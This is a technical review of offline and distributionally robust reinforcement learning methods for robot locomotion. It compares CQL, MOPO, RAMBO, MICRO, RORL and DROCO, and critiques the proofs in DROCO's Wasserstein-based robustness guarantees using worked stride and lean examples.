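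Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough to offset sampling error, the estimated value of the policy in each recorded state is at most its true value. The proof assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate, and any positive $\alpha$ is enough when updates are exact. But the true value here is the policy's value under the dynamics that produced the data.

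In the stride example, let $q$ be the share of long strides in the data. Maximising the expected reward minus $\alpha$ times the divergence gives a policy that takes the long stride with probability $q+q(1-q)/(2\alpha)$, up to a limit of 1. With $\alpha=1$:

| Long strides in the data | Long strides chosen | Mean reward in the target | Mean reward when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.5% | 7.95 | 5.11 |
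| 10% | 14.5% | 7.15 | 6.71 |

A larger $\alpha$ moves the policy closer to the data, but never makes long strides rarer than they are in the data. Conservative Q-learning therefore doesn't treat long strides as risky when they are common in the data. The policy in the second row copes better with wear only because its data contains few long strides.

MOPO applies its penalty to a learned model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, fit a model $\hat P$ to the recordings and train a policy inside it with the reward

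$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error. The model lets the policy go beyond the recorded behaviour. From recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run, with rewards changed to favour jumping, MOPO learned a policy that returned 4,017. The best recorded episode was worth 1,809 under the same rewards.

The proof replaces the model's dynamics with the true dynamics one step at a time. Each replacement changes the return by $\gamma$ times the difference between the two expected next-state values. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as this change everywhere, the penalties cover the total error, and the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the true return. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

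$$J_P(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\big\{J_P(\pi)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ that $\pi$ meets in the model. $P$ is again the dynamics behind the data.

The theoretical penalty is severe. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $u$ bounds the summed absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, then $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a total variation error of 0.01 lowers the reward by almost $2r_{\max}$. Yu and colleagues instead tune $\lambda$ and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

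*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties as measuring uncertainty from limited data rather than randomness in the environment. MOPO's original estimate mixes the two, because a predicted standard deviation includes that randomness. In the stride example, the long stride's reward has a standard deviation of 4, so any $\lambda$ above 0.25 makes the short stride look better, however many long strides the data contain. This preference happens to suit the worn robot, but the penalty responds to falls that already occur.

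Suppose instead that the long stride never fails on the healthy robot and fails half the time on the worn one. With plenty of recordings, every model predicts success with almost no spread, so the penalty nearly vanishes, as it would in MuJoCo's nearly deterministic dynamics. The policy then takes the long stride, which is the wrong choice for the worn robot.

### RAMBO's adversarial model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, do without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Their method plans for the worst model in the set

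$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}=\Big\{\hat P:\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\text{TV}}\big(\hat P_{\text{fit}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}$$

where $\hat P_{\text{fit}}$ is the model that fits the recordings best. The average covers recorded states and actions only, so a model in the set may predict anything elsewhere.

Unlike the sets in RFQI, this one is not rectangular, because all recorded states and actions share one budget $\xi$. With $\xi=0.01$, an adversary could lower a stride's probability of success by 0.1 if the stride made up the whole dataset, and by about 0.32 if it made up a tenth of it. The worst case therefore mainly changes the outcomes of rarely recorded actions. Rigter and colleagues state that, with high probability, the set contains the true dynamics, so the worst-case value is a lower bound on the value in the system that generated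 the data.

RAMBO approximates the worst model by alternating between updates of the policy and updates of the model's parameters $\phi$. The model's loss is

$$L_\phi=\lambda V^\pi_\phi-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\hat P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

The logarithm term keeps the model consistent with the recorded data, and $V^\pi_\phi$ pushes it towards outcomes that are bad for the current policy. Rigter and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0003, or to 0 on datasets where the adversary did not help. Without any adversarial updates, the total score on twelve walking-robot datasets fell from 826.2 to 694.4. The adversarial updates require extra computation because each one needs fresh simulations of the current policy in the current model.

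### How MICRO forms its Bellman target

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MICRO*, keep the worst case but train the models only once. They apply the ordinary Bellman update to recorded transitions and a more cautious one to transitions that a learned model generates. With $V(s)$ for the value of the best action in $s$, the steps are:

1. Train seven networks to predict a Gaussian distribution of next states, and keep the best five.
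2. Starting from recorded states, generate imagined trajectories of 1, 5 or 10 steps.
3. For each imagined state and action, draw one next state from each of the five models. These form the set $\mathcal{X}(s,a)$.
4. Compute the gap between the value of an imagined next state $s'$, drawn from a randomly chosen model, and the lowest value in the set:

$$f(s,a)=V(s')-\min_{\bar s\in\mathcal{X}(s,a)}V(\bar s)$$

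5. Train $Q$ towards $r+\gamma\big[V(s')-\beta f(s,a)\big]$, with $f=0$ for recorded transitions.

The bracket equals $(1-\beta)V(s')+\beta\min_{\bar s}V(\bar s)$, a mixture of the standard value and the lowest one. If the five next states have values 5, 8, 8, 9 and 10, the mean is 8, the lowest is 5, and the mixture averages 6.5 at $\beta=0.5$. For any $\beta$ up to 1, the update remains a contraction by the same argument as for the robust Bellman operator. The practical version uses soft actor-critic, which samples the next action from the policy and takes the lower of two value networks' estimates.

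Computing a target in MICRO requires only predictions from five fixed models and evaluations of $Q$. Training took about 13 hours on average for MICRO and about 36 for RAMBO.

Liu and colleagues derive the set of next states from a Wasserstein uncertainty set. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. They replace the worst dynamics within radius $\varepsilon$ by the worst next state within $\varepsilon$ of each nominal one:

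$$\inf_{P:\,W(P,P^o)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^o}\Big[\inf_{\bar s:\,d(\bar s,s')\le\varepsilon}V(\bar s)\Big]$$

The paper treats these as equivalent, but the Wasserstein radius limits the average displacement, whereas the expression on the right limits every displacement. Suppose an upright landing and a fall are 1 apart, with no other states nearby. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the Wasserstein adversary can turn 30% of landings into falls, which lowers the long stride's value from 8 to 5. The expression on the right leaves it at 8, because no single landing can move far enough to become a fall. This expression can therefore give a higher value than the worst case it replaces.

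In step 3, the ensemble's predictions replace the states within $\varepsilon$, so the user doesn't set a radius. The set is wider when the models disagree more or predict more noise. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because caution adapts to the uncertainty at each state and action. It also means that caution decreases as recordings accumulate, as it does with RRPI's ensemble, and almost disappears for a stride that never fails on the healthy robot.

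Chance outcomes keep the set wide, as they do in MOPO. If the models accurately reproduce a stride that succeeds with probability 0.8, five draws include at least one fall 67% of the time. The average target for imagined long strides is then about 5.6 at $\beta=0.5$ and 7.5 at $\beta=0.1$. The short stride's 7 lies between these, so the choice of stride depends on $\beta$, which Liu and colleagues chose separately for each dataset.

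### MICRO's guarantee

The main theorem compares MICRO's policy $\pi^\dagger$ with any other policy $\pi$. With high probability, and up to constant factors, $J(\pi)-J(\pi^\dagger)$ is at most

$$\frac{m\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}\big[\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi^\dagger)\big]+\frac{1-m}{1-\gamma}\big[\omega(\pi)+\omega(\pi^\dagger)\big]+\frac{m\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}\,\big[C(\pi)+C(\pi^\dagger)\big]$$

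Here $m$ is the share of training data that comes from the model, $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For each policy, $\eta$ is the average penalty $f$ it incurs, $\omega$ measures sampling error in the recorded data, and $C$ compares the model's error where the policy goes with its error on the data. The theorem assumes that the chosen class of value functions can closely match its own Bellman updates. The analysis also assumes that the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics.

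Liu and colleagues call the result "robust policy improvement", but both returns in the bound are for the system that produced the data, so the bound does not cover an altered robot. The theorem also does not show that using the worst case helps, since setting $\beta=0$ removes the first term and leaves a valid bound for a version without the penalty.

The bound is numerically weak, though less so than RFQI's. Its last term is about 85, against a maximum return of 100, with rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, a million transitions, a logarithm equal to 10, $m=0.95$ and both values of $C$ equal to 1.

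### Benchmark scores and perturbation tests

In tests on unaltered robots, MICRO averaged 97.1 across nine D4RL datasets. MOBILE, which penalises inconsistency between the Bellman targets of different models, averaged 96.7, a difference too small to mean much. RAMBO averaged 83.7 and IQL 76.9. MICRO had the best score on four of the nine datasets.

Liu and colleagues also ran trained policies with gravity at 0.5 to 5 times its normal value and friction at 0.5 to 1.5 times. They report that MICRO was much more robust than MOBILE and RAMBO, especially on Walker2d, but show the results only as colour maps. The comparison with MOBILE is more informative because the two methods have similar clean scores. On Walker2d, RAMBO's clean scores average 80 and MICRO's 99, so RAMBO would trail under altered gravity even if its score did not drop. Running MICRO with $\beta=0$ under the same changes would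 show whether the worst case explains the advantage.

Another set of tests corrupts the policy's observations. The attacks shift the observed state at random, to the nearby state that changes the policy's action most, or to the nearby state that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. On Walker2d, MICRO did best under the random and action-changing attacks, but RAMBO overtook it under strong value-based attacks. On HalfCheetah, RAMBO was ahead under both the action-changing and value-based attacks. These leads are notable because Rigter and colleagues designed RAMBO only to cope with limited data.

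### RORL and the difference between seeing wrongly and moving differently

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, argue that conservatism can make a policy less robust to wrong observations. They trained conservative Q-learning on Walker2d's medium data and found that small adversarial shifts in the observed state changed its value estimates sharply and lowered its performance. This is probably because the training loss constrains values only at recorded states, so the estimates can differ sharply between neighbouring states.

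RORL therefore trains on the surroundings of each recorded state. In the region within $\epsilon$ of $s$, it looks for the state $\hat s$ that maximises

$$(1-\tau)\,\delta_+^2+\tau\,\delta_-^2,\qquad \delta=Q(\hat s,a)-Q(s,a)$$

and trains $Q$ to reduce this quantity. The subscripts pick out the positive and negative parts of $\delta$. With $\tau$ below 0.5, an unfamiliar neighbour that looks too good costs more than one that looks too bad. A similar term keeps the policy's action probabilities close to each other across the region. Smoothing alone could spread high values into dangerous areas, so RORL also lowers the values of the policy's actions at neighbouring states by the standard deviation of ten value networks.

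RORL averaged 85.7 on fifteen D4RL datasets, compared with 82.9 for EDAC and 70.2 for conservative Q-learning. Its performance fell less than that of EDAC and an ensemble version of soft actor-critic under attacks on observations. Yang and colleagues trained separate policies for the two results, using regions of at most 0.01 for the benchmark and 0.01 to 0.07 for the attacks.

All of these attacks leave the robot's body and motion alone. In RORL's "min-Q" attack, the robot is in $s$ but sees $\hat s$, and the attacker minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$. In their min-Q test, Qiao and colleagues instead move the robot itself to a low-value state $\bar s$. The loss in value from such a move has two parts:

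$$Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(\bar s,\pi(\bar s))=\underbrace{Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,\pi(\bar s))}_{\text{different action}}+\underbrace{Q(s,\pi(\bar s))-Q(\bar s,\pi(\bar s))}_{\text{different state}}$$

An observation attack causes loss only by changing the policy's action, and a smooth policy keeps that loss small. Physically moving the robot adds a second loss because the robot is then in a different state. If a slight forward lean really does lead to a fall, smoothing the estimate of $Q$ cannot prevent the fall and may flatten the drop in estimated value that would steer the policy away from leaning.

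Smoothness should help when a change in dynamics puts the robot slightly outside the recorded states and the correct action is still nearly the same. For example, slightly lower friction might leave a foot a few millimetres from its usual position, where an unsmoothed policy could react erratically. Yang and colleagues also cite online work in which policies trained to withstand disturbed actions performed better under changed physical parameters, though their own experiments don't test this.

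It should help less when the new state calls for a different action, since a policy that treats a leaning robot like an upright one will not keep it from falling. A lasting change such as a stiff joint also displaces the robot at every step, and these displacements can add up to more than $\epsilon$. In the stride example, the worn robot observes its state correctly but still chooses the wrong stride.

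### Evidence on robustness as a by-product

Pessimism can provide some robustness even when it isn't designed to. RAMBO's results under strong attacks suggest this, as does RORL's ablation, in which removing the penalty on unfamiliar actions at neighbouring states did more harm than removing either smoothing term. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related result for wrong rewards. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm stays within the data, so it learns good behaviour even from wrong reward labels if every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal. The cautious dataset in the stride example works in a similar way. But the theorem does not cover changed dynamics, and a worn robot may be unable to stay within the data under any policy. Kumar and colleagues note that conservative Q-learning never evaluates unfamiliar states in training, although its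 policy may encounter them later.

Tests of standard offline methods mostly count against the by-product view. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, reported that changed dynamics could cut the performance of then-existing methods by up to 90%. During training, their method transforms a learned model's predictions to imitate changes in the robot's physical properties, and conditions the policy on the transformation used. At deployment, the policy estimates the transformation from its observations. Over more than 100 altered settings, this often succeeded where a strong offline baseline failed, so deliberate variation added robustness that the baseline's pessimism had not provided.

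*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) disturbs the action after the policy has chosen it. This amounts to a change of dynamics, because the same chosen action now leads to a different next state. The raw returns below are for TD3+BC on HalfCheetah:

| Training data | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Adversarial disturbance |
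|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11,713 | 9,034 | 1,227 |
| Medium | 5,739 | 5,329 | 3,568 |

The policy trained on expert data lost 90% of its return under the adversarial disturbance and ended with a much lower return than the policy trained on medium data. Both used the same pessimistic algorithm, so the data made a large difference. On Hopper, the offline methods BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL did about as well as online algorithms under random disturbances and slightly worse under adversarial ones. The online algorithms have no pessimism about data, so these results suggest that such pessimism does not reliably give robustness.

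More recent evidence is limited. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies from offline model-based methods often lack robustness at deployment and that small adversarial noise can cause large losses. It trains the model and policy together against a worst case, much as RAMBO does, but with robustness as the stated aim. *GEM* (2026) rescales the masses of robots' body parts after training. On AntMaze, every method, including plain imitation, fell to almost zero. The paper attributes this to the test procedure, which it describes as uninformative for tasks that reward only reaching the goal, so the result cannot settle whether pessimism helps.

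A planner that wants both kinds of protection can ask for them separately, as in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In schematic form, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat P\in\mathcal{C}_n}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_\sigma(\hat P)}J_P(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{C}_n$ contains the nominal dynamics that are still plausible after $n$ recordings, and $\mathcal{U}_\sigma(\hat P)$ contains the changes that might follow. More recordings can shrink $\mathcal{C}_n$ but not $\mathcal{U}_\sigma$, so the margin for later change remains.

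## DROCO's Bellman operator and what its proofs guarantee

DROCO uses a single margin of caution to cover the difference between the source and target dynamics, and whatever is left of that margin protects against changes after training. Qiao and colleagues, who presented the method at ICLR 2026, apply this caution only to source data and use ordinary Bellman updates for target data. They give proofs that this provides both train-time and test-time robustness. The proofs have several gaps, most of which can be repaired, but applying no caution to target data leaves part of the policy unprotected.

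### One Bellman update for each dataset

Let $V_Q(s)$ be the highest value of any action in the support of the behaviour policy $\hat\mu$:

$$V_Q(s)=\max_{a:\,\hat\mu(a\mid s)>0}Q(s,a)$$

Using this in-sample maximum keeps IQL's protection against unfamiliar actions. The robust cross-domain Bellman operator, or RCB operator, then treats a transition according to the dataset it comes from. For target data it is the standard in-sample update:

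$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{RCB}}Q)(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{tar}}(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_Q(s')\big]$$

For source data it takes the worst case over a Wasserstein uncertainty set of radius $\epsilon$ around the source dynamics:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{RCB}}Q)(s,a)=r+\gamma\inf_{P:\,W(P,\,P_{\text{src}}(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V_Q(s')\big]$$

A learner with only a fixed dataset can't search through these alternative dynamics. Qiao and colleagues therefore replace the source update by a "practical" version, which looks for the worst state near each recorded next state:

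$$(\hat{\mathcal{T}}_{\text{RCB}}Q)(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{src}}(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\inf_{\bar s:\,d(s',\bar s)\le\epsilon}V_Q(\bar s)\Big]$$

The dataset contains $s'$, so adding noise to $s'$ is enough to produce candidates for $\bar s$. (The full algorithm draws them from an ensemble of learned models instead.) Both robustness proofs concern this practical version.

Suppose a robot's lean runs from 0 (upright) to 1 (fallen). A state's value is 1 for any lean up to 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at a lean of 1. A bold step brings the source robot to a lean of 0.55 and the target robot to 0.6. Ignoring discounting and any reward for the step itself, the step is worth 0.8 in the target. An ordinary update on the source recording gives 0.9, which is 0.1 too high. The worst state within $\epsilon=0.1$ of the recorded one is a lean of 0.65, so the practical operator gives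 0.7, which is 0.1 too low.

Propositions 4.1 and 4.3 prove that both versions of the operator are $\gamma$-contractions. The argument used for ordinary and robust updates also applies here because neither the supported actions nor the nearby states depend on $Q$.

The proofs treat source and target transitions separately, but the same state and action can occur in both datasets, in which case the definition gives two different Bellman targets. A squared-error fit gives a weighted average of the two. An average of two $\gamma$-contractions with fixed weights is itself a $\gamma$-contraction, so the iteration still converges, but the value it converges to depends on the weights. When errors are small, the loss that Qiao and colleagues state gives both datasets the same total weight, regardless of size. If the bold step makes up the same fraction of each dataset, its fitted value is therefore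 0.75, halfway between 0.7 and 0.8.

### The train-time and test-time bounds

Proposition 4.4 compares the learned values $\hat Q$ with $Q^*$, the values of the best target policy that uses only supported actions. It needs two assumptions. $Q$ must be $K$-Lipschitz in the state for every action, and the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each source next state must contain every next state that the target system could produce from the same state and action. Then, for every state and action in the source data,

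$$Q^*(s,a)-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon K}{1-\gamma}\le\hat Q(s,a)\le Q^*(s,a)$$

The upper bound holds because the lowest value in the ball is no higher than the value of any possible target outcome, and so no higher than their average. Source data therefore can't cause overestimation. For the lower bound, the worst state in the ball and every target outcome lie within $\epsilon$ of the source next state, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart and one update loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon K$. Each later update discounts the earlier loss and adds a new one, so the total is at most $2\gamma\epsilon K(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, which is the gap in the formula.

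The induction applies the same comparison at each later state, so those states also need updates from one of the two datasets. The comparison holds trivially for updates from target data, since they are already correct. The proof does not apply to the network's estimates at states that neither dataset covers.

Proposition 4.5 deals with deployment. Let $P_{\text{per}}$ be the perturbed dynamics, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\hat V$ its learned value function. For starting states in the source data, the claim is

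$$V^{\pi}_{\text{per}}(s_0)\ge\hat V(s_0)\quad\text{if}\quad W\big(P_{\text{per}}(\cdot\mid s,a),P_{\text{tar}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le c\ \text{ for all } s,a$$

The threshold $c$ is the largest number for which a ball of radius $c$ around any target outcome still fits inside the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the corresponding source next state. If the largest distance between a source next state and a possible target outcome is $D$, then with ordinary Euclidean distance

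$$c=\epsilon-D$$

The radius thus first has to pay for the mismatch between source and target, and only the rest protects against wear. The proof runs as follows:

1. The ball around the target outcome lies inside the ball around the source next state, so its lowest value is at least as high.
2. If the deployment environment moves every target outcome by at most $c$, the average value of its next states is at least the average of those lowest values.
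3. Taking one step in the deployment environment and then receiving $\hat V$ is therefore worth at least $\hat V$ from the start.
4. The same holds for a second step, a third and so on. In the limit, the policy's true value in the deployment environment is at least $\hat V$.

In the lean example, $D$ is 0.05. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the guarantee covers wear that increases the lean by at most 0.05. A robot with the maximum covered wear reaches a lean of 0.65, where its value is 0.7, which equals the learned estimate.

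Proposition 4.5 also implies that, on an unchanged target, the policy's clean return is at least $\hat V$. By Proposition 4.4, $\hat V$ is at most $2\gamma\epsilon K/(1-\gamma)$ below the best achievable value, so the clean return is too. Proposition 4.4 alone doesn't give this guarantee because it bounds only the value estimates.

Suppose the robot can also take a careful step that is always worth 0.72, and that only the source data contain the bold step:

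| Radius $\epsilon$ | Learned value of the bold step | Extra lean covered, $c$ | Policy's choice | Value in the unchanged target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 | Bold | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.05 | Careful | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Careful | 0.72 |

Qiao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, once the ball covers the target outcomes, a larger $\epsilon$ extends the protection to stronger changes but lowers performance in the unchanged target. In practice it is hard to know where a given $\epsilon$ falls in this trade-off. Measuring $D$ would require replaying the source actions in the target system. Because one $\epsilon$ serves the whole dataset, the worst mismatch among a million transitions determines how much of $\epsilon$ is left to cover wear.

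A larger radius $\epsilon$ also weakens the guarantee. Proposition 4.5 compares the policy's performance with its estimated value, and a large $\epsilon$ lowers that estimate. If rewards are never negative, every policy achieves a value of at least zero, so the guarantee is trivial when the estimate is zero. The proposition doesn't compare the learned policy with one trained by ordinary updates, so it doesn't establish which would do better on a worn robot.

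### Average displacement and largest displacement

The practical operator is based on Proposition 4.2, which treats the worst case over a Wasserstein ball as equivalent to moving each next state to the worst state within distance $\epsilon$. As with MICRO, the two are not equivalent, because the Wasserstein distance limits only the average displacement.

Huang and colleagues give the exact formula, for values between 0 and $B$:

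$$\inf_{P:\,W(P,P^o)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\max_{0\le\eta\le B/\epsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^o}\Big[\min_y\big(V(y)+\eta\|s'-y\|\big)\Big]-\eta\epsilon\Big\}$$

The proof relies on the transport duality in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016). Here $\eta$ acts as a penalty per unit of distance. The adversary may move each next state anywhere in the state space, not just within $\epsilon$ of its original position, but incurs this penalty for the distance moved.

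When the next state has a lean of 0 and $\epsilon=0.1$, leaving the robot at 0 gives a value of 1 with no penalty. Moving it to a lean of 1 gives a value of 0 plus a penalty of $\eta$, and no lean in between gives a lower total than both of these. The expression in braces is therefore $\min(1,\eta)-0.1\eta$, whose maximum is 0.9, at $\eta=1$. The adversary reaches 0.9 by moving a tenth of the probability a distance of 1, an average displacement of 0.1. The pointwise rule gives 1, because every lean up to 0.1 has a value of 1. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the exact worst case is 0.5, but the pointwise rule still gives 1.

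The pointwise rule always gives a value at least as high as the exact worst case, because moving every state by at most $\epsilon$ also keeps the average displacement within $\epsilon$. Any error therefore makes the rule not cautious enough.

The proof goes wrong in its last step. Qiao and colleagues derive the correct dual for the Wasserstein problem and then identify it with the Lagrange dual of the pointwise problem. But the value of a Lagrange dual can be lower than the minimum it is meant to equal. For a single next state, the two would be equal if the value function were convex.

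With several possible next states, the pointwise rule can differ from the Wasserstein problem even when the value function is convex. The pointwise rule lets each state move by up to $\epsilon$, whereas the Wasserstein problem limits only the average distance moved. Suppose a convex value function falls linearly from 1 at position 0 to 0 at position 1 and stays at 0 beyond it. Two next states, at positions 0.5 and 3, are equally likely. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the pointwise rule moves the first state to 0.6, which gives an average value of $(0.4+0)/2=0.2$. The Wasserstein adversary leaves the second state in place, because its value is already 0, and moves the first by 0.2 to 0.7. This gives an average value of $(0.3+0)/2=0.15$.

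In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) derived the pointwise rule for one sampled next state, explicitly assuming that the value function and the distance are convex. They added that value functions need not be convex, and used the rule to motivate a new objective, which they defined directly. In MICRO, Liu and colleagues also went from the dual to the pointwise problem, but without the convexity assumption, and DROCO's operator follows MICRO's.

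The pointwise rule can still be useful when it isn't equivalent to a Wasserstein worst case. Kuang and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic, trained online in a simulator, and approximated the worst nearby value by

$$V(s)-\epsilon\,\|\nabla V(s)\|_1$$

which is accurate when $V$ is nearly linear over a small region. The resulting policies coped better with altered mass and friction than ordinary soft actor-critic did, with almost the same return in the unaltered simulator. Kuang and colleagues used a radius of 0.005 on normalised observations. At 0.01 and above, the policies could become too cautious to perform well.

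### Repairing the test-time condition

The error in Proposition 4.2 carries over to step 2 of the proof of Proposition 4.5. Let the source and target robots both reach a lean of 0, so that $c=\epsilon=0.1$. The practical operator then gives a value of 1. A deployment environment that makes the robot fall one time in ten is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, but the policy earns only 0.9 there. Proposition 4.5 guarantees at least 1, so it is false as stated.

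Replacing the ordinary Wasserstein distance with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures changes by the largest displacement, makes both Proposition 4.2 and step 2 correct. Under this distance, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains only distributions that can be reached from the nominal one by moving probability no further than $\epsilon$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst case over such a ball equals the average, over the nominal distribution, of the worst case within $\epsilon$ of each point. However, the deployment environment must then satisfy a stronger condition, which rules out rare but large accidents.

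For MuJoCo robots, the stronger condition is little more restrictive. If the target and the worn robot both have deterministic dynamics, each state and action leads to a single next state in each robot, and both distances equal the distance between those two states. Kuang and colleagues note that their objective agrees with the Wasserstein one if all transitions are deterministic. The adversary's transitions must also be deterministic, because the counterexample starts from a deterministic robot and lets the adversary add randomness.

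A stiff joint stop may leave most movements unchanged and alter a few drastically, but the proposition still requires $c$ to cover the largest change. The proof would still work if the condition applied only to the states and actions that the policy encounters in the deployment environment.

Another repair keeps the ordinary Wasserstein distance and accepts a weaker promise. If $\hat V$ is $K$-Lipschitz, an average displacement of $c$ lowers the expected next value by at most $cK$. Adding up this loss over all steps gives

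$$V^{\pi}_{\text{per}}(s_0)\ge\hat V(s_0)-\frac{\gamma cK}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $c=0.05$ and $K=10$, the allowance is 49.5, which is a lot when no return can exceed 100.

A designer could also use the exact dual in the Bellman update. Huang and colleagues show that the resulting operator is a $\gamma$-contraction, but each evaluation requires a search over $\eta$ and a minimum over the entire state space. This weakens one of Qiao and colleagues' reasons for choosing a Wasserstein set. They say that its dual has a closed form that turns changes in dynamics into displaced states, while other sets have more complicated duals, but that closed form belongs to the ∞-Wasserstein set. Their choice still has an advantage over sets based on probability ratios, because the displaced states can include ones that the source system cannot produce.

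### Covering every possible outcome

Both robustness bounds require the ball around a source next state to contain every possible target next state, however unlikely. If the target's next state has Gaussian noise, every state is possible, so no finite radius is large enough. DROCO's own models of the target predict Gaussian distributions, so the requirement cannot be met under those models.

Bounded randomness can be nearly as bad. In the stride example, the source robot always lands upright and the target robot falls one time in five. If a fall and an upright landing are a distance of 1 apart, the ball must have a radius of at least 1. Each source landing then has a fall within its ball, so the practical operator values the long stride at 0, when the correct target value is 8. Even if the target robot fell only once in a million strides, the ball would need the same radius and the operator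 would still value the stride at 0.

In a deterministic simulator the condition is much easier to meet, because the ball has to contain only one target outcome. But the radius must still cover the largest mismatch, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a source far from the target makes $\epsilon$ too large and the policy overly cautious.

The Lipschitz assumption offers a way to drop the requirement of complete coverage. Let $X$ be the distance from a source next state to the random next state that the target would produce. An outcome outside the ball is $X-\epsilon$ away from its edge, so the lowest value in the ball exceeds the value of that outcome by at most $K(X-\epsilon)$. With the subscript $+$ again marking the positive part, the upper bound becomes

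$$\hat Q(s,a)\le Q^*(s,a)+\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\,\max\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\epsilon)_+\big]$$

where the maximum is over source transitions. This assumes that $V_Q$ is $K$-Lipschitz throughout training. For a one-dimensional Gaussian centred on the source next state, with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 1.2% of outcomes fall outside a ball of radius 0.05. They fall only slightly outside, however, so at $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=10$ the possible overestimate is about 0.08. The corresponding correction for a deployment environment that moves outcomes by up to $c$ replaces $\epsilon$ by $\epsilon-c$. Small unbounded noise is therefore a fault in the statement of the propositions more than a danger in practice. Rare falls remain a problem, because they are large displacements.

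### The size of the train-time gap

The lower bound in Proposition 4.4 is valid under its assumptions but says little at ordinary settings. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $K=10$, the gap is

$$\frac{2\times0.99\times0.05\times10}{0.01}=99$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 100. The proposition would still hold if a learned value were 1 where the correct value is 100. Qiao and colleagues also allow negative rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1, values range from −100 to 100, and the gap is about half of that range.

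The gap is so large because the bound assumes the maximum loss at every step, forever. A single update can lose up to 0.99, nearly the whole reward for one step. Actual losses may be much smaller. In the lean example, where $K=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound allows an underestimate of 0.4 for the one step, but the true underestimate is 0.1.

Replacing $2\epsilon$ with $\epsilon+D$ can tighten the bound a little, because the worst state is at most $\epsilon$ from the source next state and the target outcome is at most $D$ from that same state. If $D$ is 0.02, the gap falls from 99 to 69.3. With a perfect source, where $D=0$, it would still be 49.5. The gap is proportional to the radius in the original formula, so $\epsilon=0.005$ gives 9.9. A radius that small is useful only if the source robot is already very close to the target.

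### Actions that only one of two neighbouring states supports

The lower bound has another gap, which concerns the step from $Q$ to $V_Q$. The Lipschitz assumption compares the value of the same action in two states. The proof takes the best supported action $a^*$ at a target outcome $s^*$ and uses it at the worst state $\bar s$ in the ball:

$$V_Q(\bar s)\ge Q(\bar s,a^*)\ge Q(s^*,a^*)-2\epsilon K$$

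The first inequality holds only if $a^*$ is also in the support of the behaviour policy at $\bar s$.

Suppose two states are 0.01 apart, and in both, one action is worth 10 and another is worth 2. $Q$ is the same in both states, so $K=0$ and the proposition's bound on the gap is zero. But if the behaviour policy only takes the worse action in the second state, $V_Q$ drops from 10 to 2. A worst-case search that finds the second state will underestimate the first by up to 8 before discounting.

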